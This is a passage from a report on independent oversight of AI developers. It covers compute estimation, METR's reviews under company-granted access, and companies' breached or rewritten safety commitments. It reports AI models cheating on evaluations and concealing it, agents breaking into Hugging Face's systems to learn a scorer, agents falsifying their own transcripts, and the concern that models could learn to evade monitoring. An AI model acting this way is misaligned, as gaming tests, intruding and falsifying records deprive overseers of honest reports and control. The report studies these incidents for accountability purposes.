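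These results are good for a screening tool, but five to ten wrong accusations in every hundred are too many for a monitor to name a company on this evidence alone. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) proposes an alternative based on the order of the parent model's training examples, but it requires the original developer's records.

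### Estimating a data centre's capacity

Outsiders can't run these tests on a model they can't access, but they can look for the data centre where it is trained. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the equipment needed to remove that heat is hard to hide. Analysts look for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. Data centre developers normally need air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the permits often list the number of generators and their power.

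Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, as an example. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, which it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts this into 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute remove 4,396 watts of heat:

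144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the computers draw somewhat less power than the cooling capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility's peak power is 1.2 times that of its computers and that cooling capacity falls between the two. On those assumptions, the computers in this building draw roughly 175 to 210 MW at peak.

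Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the whole site has 237 MW of power for computing and chips equivalent to about 199,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI inferred a mix of four types of Google chip, partly from when each type was available, rather than from a count. The conversion from megawatts to chips is therefore less certain than the cooling estimate.

The hardware formula for training compute then gives the site's potential. Epoch AI rates an H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format that it believes most frontier training runs use. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed:

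199,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day

At that rate, Google could pass the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's law in just over a week. The total depends heavily on the other assumptions. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity compared with the estimate | 1.4 times lower | 1.4 times higher |
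| Share of peak speed achieved | 30% | 50% |
| Length of training run | 30 days | 100 days |
| Training compute | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Both totals assume that Google devotes the entire site to one training run. It may instead be using the site to answer customers' questions, in which case the training compute is zero. Epoch AI says that such data centres may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of Omaha as "speculative". Google could also spread one run over several sites and exceed the high case.

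The Omaha example makes the method look more reliable than it is. Epoch AI has been able to check its estimates against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and they were almost perfect in both. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of other reference figures, such as those based on the number of chips, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an implausible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

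Combining several sources gives a better estimate. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Different trackers can still disagree. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI found Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Outsiders can't easily find out why, because SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it. Epoch AI publishes its method, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

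Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. A monitor can therefore use the database to argue that a company had enough capacity for a large training run, but finding no suitable site in it is poor evidence that the company lacked that capacity.

Suppose that Astra's answers shift in the same week that a new OpenAI data centre starts up. A monitor could reasonably report that the service had changed and that the company probably had more capacity. The monitor couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the weights, edited its standing instructions to the model or updated its server software, or whether it was using the new chips to train a successor or to serve customers. If OpenAI later published a successor's weights, a descent test could show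 whether it shared an origin with an earlier open model. The monitor still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had run the safety tests it promised, because testing a model for dangerous abilities leaves no trace in its answers, its weights or the data centre's cooling towers.

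## Reviews that depend on access granted by the developer

To find out whether a company ran the safety tests it promised, an outsider needs access that only the company can grant. The company usually also decides how long the access lasts and has some say over what the outsider can publish. Access comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What the outsider can use | What it can help confirm |
|---|---|---|
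| The public model | The same service as any customer | The released model behaves as the system card describes |
| Testing before release | An unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards | Outsiders tested the model before launch, and the company's danger rating is plausible |
| Documents and interviews | Unredacted reports, internal data, answers from staff | The company's public account matches what it knew |
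| A place inside the company | Internal tools, training records, daily contact with staff | Staff follow the company's rules, even for models that it never releases |

The first level of access adds nothing to the public evidence. At the second, an evaluator may get a version of the model without the safeguards that can hide a dangerous ability. The third can reveal what a company left out of its system card. At the fourth, an evaluator could see whether a training run had stopped.

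METR has worked at all four levels, and two of its reviews in the summer of 2026 show how much the terms of access matter.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release

OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. It also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem, and answered a questionnaire on risk. METR published its findings on 26 June but did not state how long it had had access to the model.

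METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The attempt ran into trouble because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

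| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the outside test was inconclusive on the point that mattered most for the framework.

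METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, and had told METR about them. This suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. Reasoning this way avoids punishing a company for being candid, but the incidents mostly show that OpenAI can catch a model that misbehaves clumsily. METR itself warned that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection, and that testing before release cannot rule this out on its own.

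METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reported making no changes to its conclusions or tone. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR fairly warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", since they see only the reviews that a company has allowed a reviewer to publish.

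### Investigating the July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined what the agents had done and describe how they did so in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, worked for METR on contract.

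On 29 July the reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and asked for the seventh question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice, for a total of six days.

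The extra visits gave the reviewers much better evidence. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on their initial set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The reviewers also received about 1.2 million entries from the board and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. To check for missing transcripts, they tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

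Six days was still very little time for so much material. At 250 words a minute, one person would have needed about 32 working years to read all 1,300 or so transcripts if they averaged a million tokens, and many were longer than that. The reviewers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also produced some of the transcripts. OpenAI provided the computing, worth roughly $400,000, for free.

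The reviewers couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask the company for data. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the review. The reviewers stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting decisions. They stood by their findings, but the admission shows that a company can influence a report in ways other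 than redaction.

The reviewers concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked. The reviewers also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI's critics would have had little chance of establishing any of this from outside.

But the report could not establish whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises. The agreed scope left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also left out similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents a day before the agreement, and according to The Decoder, it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks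 or months.

### Comparing public claims with private evidence

Reviewers can learn more about a company's conduct by reading the documents behind its public claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see information the public would not see. Later reviews covered other Anthropic risk reports.

Reviewers can still disagree with the company that gives them access. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR says it saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and a draft of the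 company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one indicator that the factor was 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it suggested a wider margin below two than the private figures supported, and readers of the public report alone could not have known this.

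A second review of Anthropic's pace of research was more thorough, but readers could check less of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

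METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check. He argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap.

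That is a serious reason to keep the details secret. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR's table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss at least shows readers where they have to take its word.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, but the results so far differ considerably.

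Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test its models. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access.

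Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic appears to have accepted less control than it sought.

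Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first study a narrow topic and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third, with similar publication rights and employee-like access.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and presented them as a first phase. The table compares the arrangements at both companies.

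| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or legally privileged material; model architecture generally off limits |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty (Accenture) | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Less access than METR and weaker publication rights |
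| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the review METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
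| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a simple right of approval. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

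OpenAI shares important material with the four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources evaluators may receive, depending on their task. But thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and that their engagements are short. On this evidence, OpenAI has not yet matched the pledge. Anthropic has come much closer with METR, though not with its other evaluators.

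So far there is little to judge the embedded teams by. McCandlish described the November study of Anthropic's research as separate from the September pledge. METR's *Updates*, which runs to 5 November, lists nothing identified as the work of the new team at Anthropic. It does list two earlier exercises that used such access, both of which found new vulnerabilities. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. A company's claim that it monitors its internal models is much more credible once an outsider has tried to defeat the monitoring.

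### Independence and its price

OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own reviewers, which gives the reviewers a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the team. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

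Payment is a related problem, although arrangements vary. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies provide access and free tokens. Critics have still questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would probably harm it less than it would a small evaluator.

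Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, even though it lists freedom from financial dependence among its requirements for evaluators. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on this contract, but it has an interest in keeping it. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that independent evaluators must, at minimum, have no other significant business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, which would weaken the financial tie only if Anthropic also stopped choosing the evaluator.

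Developers have two good arguments for restricting access. The first is security, since every reviewer with sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The second is that reviewers may work for several rivals, so a careless one could pass on trade secrets. METR partly addresses this by keeping its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

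These arguments support strict handling of information and some redactions. They are weaker reasons for a developer to limit a reviewer's questions or choose the interviewees. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can protect most of its secrets without a veto over the reviewer's conclusions.

Time is harder to negotiate, because even a generous agreement can leave too few people to do the review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six people can still investigate a few important questions well, which is useful as long as readers don't take their silence about everything else as approval.

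Interviews are also of little use if employees are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed it had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Either way, one of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators at OpenAI depend on those colleagues for context that isn't in any document.

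Despite these problems, a restricted review is usually better than none. Outsiders would not know how the August risk report differed from its private version if METR had refused to work with redactions. But a company could take credit for a full inspection when it has allowed only a partial one, so the terms of access need to appear beside the findings.

### Checking whether a company follows its own framework

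Most of these reviews assess how dangerous a model is or how good the company's evidence is. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes similar assessments, to be done regularly, of alignment, control over internal agents and how much AI speeds up research. As thezvi notes, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

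A compliance review would judge each of a company's decisions against the version of its safety framework in force at the time. For example, to check OpenAI's promise to withhold High models until its safeguards are sufficient, a reviewer would need the test results for each model, the date of the decision, the names of those who approved it and a record of the safeguards in place that day. The dates are simple to check. Whether the safeguards were sufficient is a technical judgement, which the reviewer could either make independently or review only to confirm that the right people made it by the right procedure.

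That choice affects who should do the work. An accounting or consulting firm knows how to test records and approvals, while organisations such as METR and SecureBio are better able to assess dangerous capabilities. A joint team could do both. A government inspector could also demand documents if it had the legal power.

The level of assurance matters as much as the choice of reviewer. Auditors distinguish between limited assurance, where they report that nothing they saw suggests a breach, and reasonable assurance, where they gather enough evidence to state that the company complied in all important respects. A few interviews and a sample of documents might be enough for limited assurance, but reasonable assurance would require the reviewer to test the company's records, and probably to see a complete list of its models, including those it has never released. None of the METR reviews described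 here offers reasonable assurance that a company followed its framework.

Existing commitments only partly provide for independent review. Under the third version of Anthropic's policy, an independent reviewer must examine a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the capability condition as a very high bar. Anthropic also decides whether its own redactions are significant, and the required review covers only the report, not everything the framework requires. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a broader clause on outside auditors, which OpenAI cites in support of its new assessments.

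A company could release a model without a promised safeguard and still pass even a thorough compliance review if it deleted the promise first. A useful reviewer would therefore also report which commitments the company had changed since the last review, and whether it changed them before or after it knew the model's test results.

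## Reported breaches and weakened promises

Outsiders found most of the best-documented breaches by comparing what a company had promised with what it had published, and when.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report that day. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the industry frontier. Its benchmark claim makes it hard to argue that the promise did not cover this model. Under the Seoul commitments, Google had also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing its models' risks.

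Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the missing report on 9 April in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A week earlier, Google had told them that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming". PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports in its timeline *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google gave TechCrunch a different reason on 3 April, saying the release was "experimental". Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

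The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, because anyone on the internet could use the model. Google's better defence is that the White House text sets no deadline, so a late report still counts. Critics therefore have a strong case that Google violated the purpose of the promise, but a weaker case that it violated the wording.

The promise about outside testers took longer to resolve. The first card didn't mention any. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't name them. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), published on 29 August, UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust and asked it to name the testers and publish a timetable for future reports. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 signatories, but the letter's web page lists 63. The signatories slightly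 overstated the delay by writing that the card appeared a month after release.

About five months after the release, Google replied in a statement to TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google thus named a government body that had tested the model, but it gave no dates, so the statement didn't show whether the institute had tested the model before the launch.

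In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how The Midas Project questioned Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The update, released on 12 February, scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Google first replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety checks. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That is plausible, but a score can also rise when a model runs longer on each question, and outsiders couldn't see which model was answering.

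### OpenAI's GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A company spokesperson said the next day that the model wouldn't get its own card because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

OpenAI was probably right, going by the wording of the White House commitments. GPT-4.1 was better than the older GPT-4o at some tasks, and in OpenAI's own comparison, paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. But that didn't put GPT-4.1 ahead of the industry, because OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before GPT-4.1.

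The case is still useful because OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 was outside the scope, and it only had to say so. People had also been using the model without knowing what it was, since, as Willison noted on launch day, it had spent the previous two weeks on OpenRouter under the name Quasar. Some safety results came out later. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. Readers would want such results at launch, whether or not the model counted as frontier.

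### xAI's late framework and the missing Grok 4 report

xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. It was a draft in more than name. Most of its limits appeared as "X%" with an example in brackets, and it applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May.

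The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed that date, and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported it on 13 May. xAI dated the final version 20 August, 102 days late by its own timetable. Gallagher calls it six months late because she counts from the Seoul deadline. Both figures are fair, but the first is measured against xAI's own plan and the second against a pledge to governments. The draft was full of placeholders, and it met the Seoul pledge only if such a document counts as a framework. The Midas Project (2025) counted xAI among ten signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

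Meanwhile xAI had released Grok 4, on 9 July according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page. xAI never joined the White House commitments, but at Seoul it had agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. Eight days after the release, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that there was no system card. xAI didn't answer her questions. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

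xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, came 42 days after the release, and it contained results the public should have had in July. On a test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71%, depending on the version, while expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI itself called biology the area of highest concern and relied on filters to block dangerous requests.

The delay also means that the card can't show what protection Grok 4 had at launch, because xAI tested the versions "now available" to customers in August, with the safeguards it had by then. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, claims that there were no meaningful safeguards in July. The post also reports that the model still answered a direct request about making a nerve agent about a week after the card appeared, although xAI had reported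 that it answered at most 1% of harmful queries. The model later refused. One such request doesn't disprove an average over thousands, but it suggests that xAI's test questions were easier to refuse than real ones.

### A limit that xAI set and then exceeded

The clearest breach concerns a smaller model, Grok Code Fast 1. In its final framework, xAI (2025) required any system it deployed to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions used to measure how often a model's answers under pressure to lie conflict with what it says it believes when asked separately. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

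xAI acknowledged in the card that the rate was higher than Grok 4's 43%, but didn't mention its own limit. It wrote that the result raised no serious concern because the model was for coding and people were unlikely to use it as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. These may be sensible reasons for having a different limit, but the framework had no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the same card, xAI stated that customers could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

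AI Lab Watch spotted the breach, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, quoting the watchdog's complaint that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The complaint is fair in that xAI never admitted the breach, but xAI did publish the number that revealed it.

Exceeding the limit doesn't show that the model was dangerous. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model will follow an instruction to mislead, which has little to do with whether it pursues its own goals. It also points out that refusals and evasive answers count as not lying, so even a model that passes may rarely be honest. Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. xAI broke its promise, but keeping it would have given the public little protection. According to Gallagher, xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the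 limit.

### Promises that companies rewrote

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied deployment to OpenAI's assessment of its own model. In April 2025, Version 2 added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's release happened, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

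The announcement condition makes this clause easier to check than most escape clauses. But the company's promise now also depends on what its least careful competitor does. If AI Lab Watch is right about Grok 4's safeguards at launch, that release could arguably have triggered the clause within three months of its adoption.

The change also shows why monitors need to track dates. OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini as the first launch under Version 2 of the framework. GPT-4.1 came out two days earlier, so anyone checking that model against the framework has to use the previous version.

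Anthropic's revision went further. Gallagher summarises the original Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of conditional promises: "if a model hits capability X, implement safeguard Y, or pause." Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

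Two people at Anthropic explained why it had changed its policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't keep making commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

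Karnofsky argues that if crossing a threshold would force a ruinous pause, the people who run the tests have a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A strict promise could then produce worse information about danger than a loose one. But this is mainly an argument against letting the company judge its own tests. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, although that wouldn't have answered Kaplan's point about competitors.

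Competition was a foreseeable problem. Gallagher cites a July 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Anthropic's rewrite alone doesn't prove a general rule, but the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

### How trackers detect a changed page

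OpenAI and Anthropic published their new versions openly, but companies can also change a page without telling anyone. A monitor can detect such a change only with a copy of the old page.

A program downloads each page at regular intervals, strips out the menus and layout, and saves the text with the date and time. It then compares the new text with the previous copy and marks every added or deleted word. A person reads the marked passages and decides whether the change matters.

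Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has tracked AI companies' policies since 11 November 2025. It checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, so it can normally date a change to within about 12 hours. It focuses on the rules for using AI products, so monitoring safety promises also requires tracking frameworks and model cards. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

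Occasional archived copies give much rougher dates. PauseAI's timeline links to copies of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card from 17 April and 2 May 2025. These can show that Google added the sentence about external testers, but only that it did so within a 15-day period. The more exact date of 28 April has to come from other evidence.

The date printed on a document isn't a reliable guide to when it was last changed. The first version of the Grok 4 card credited some third-party testing to the UK AI Security Institute. AI Lab Watch found that xAI removed the institute's name on 21 or 22 August without announcing it and left the card dated 20 August. xAI kept the claim that outside tests had found Grok 4 less capable at hacking than a human professional. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a request from the institute, but a reader of the current card couldn't tell that the name had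 been removed.

Comparing xAI's draft framework with the final one shows how much can depend on a single verb:

| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the police about an imminent threat | "We would immediately notify and cooperate" | "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify and cooperate" |
| A system that makes a catastrophe more likely | "we would temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
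| Lying on the MASK test | Below "X%", with 50% as an example | Below 50%, as a condition of deployment |
| Scores on tests of virology and hacking | Example limits, such as 15% and 30% | The same tests, with no limits |

The first two changes turned things xAI would do into things it might do. The third made a promise firmer, and xAI broke that promise within a week. A program would flag all four changes, along with dozens of harmless edits, but could not rank them.

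Text comparison works badly on a complete rewrite such as Anthropic's Version 3.0, because almost every line differs. Someone then has to list the old promises and look for each one in the new document. Comparison software can also miss a change if the company publishes the new version at a different address and leaves the old page in place.

### Breaking a promise and revising it

A company breaks a promise when it acts against the text in force at the time. If it revises the text first, the same action may comply. If xAI had raised its MASK limit to 75% the day before it released Grok Code Fast 1, the release would not have been a breach, but the public would have received the same model with the same tendency to lie.

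Openly revising a commitment is better than breaching it in one respect, because outsiders find out and can object before the company relies on the new text. A revision can also be right, as when a company drops a test it has learned is useless. But a revision may matter far more than a breach. xAI's breach concerned one coding model, whereas Anthropic's rewrite applies to every model it builds from then on.

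When a company weakens a promise after seeing test results that would have triggered a pause, the revision has the same effect as a breach. A company that does so before it has any model near the threshold may have changed its mind about the policy. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than ten weeks after Version 3.0 took effect, and the public record doesn't show whether early results from that model contributed to the change.

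Companies can also interpret a commitment narrowly without changing its text. Google did this when it called a public model experimental, and The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of doing the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. These disputes are the hardest to settle because the company can point to wording that arguably supports it, and no one has the authority to rule on what that wording means.

### What the cases have in common

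| Case | What an outsider could see at release | Time until correction | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
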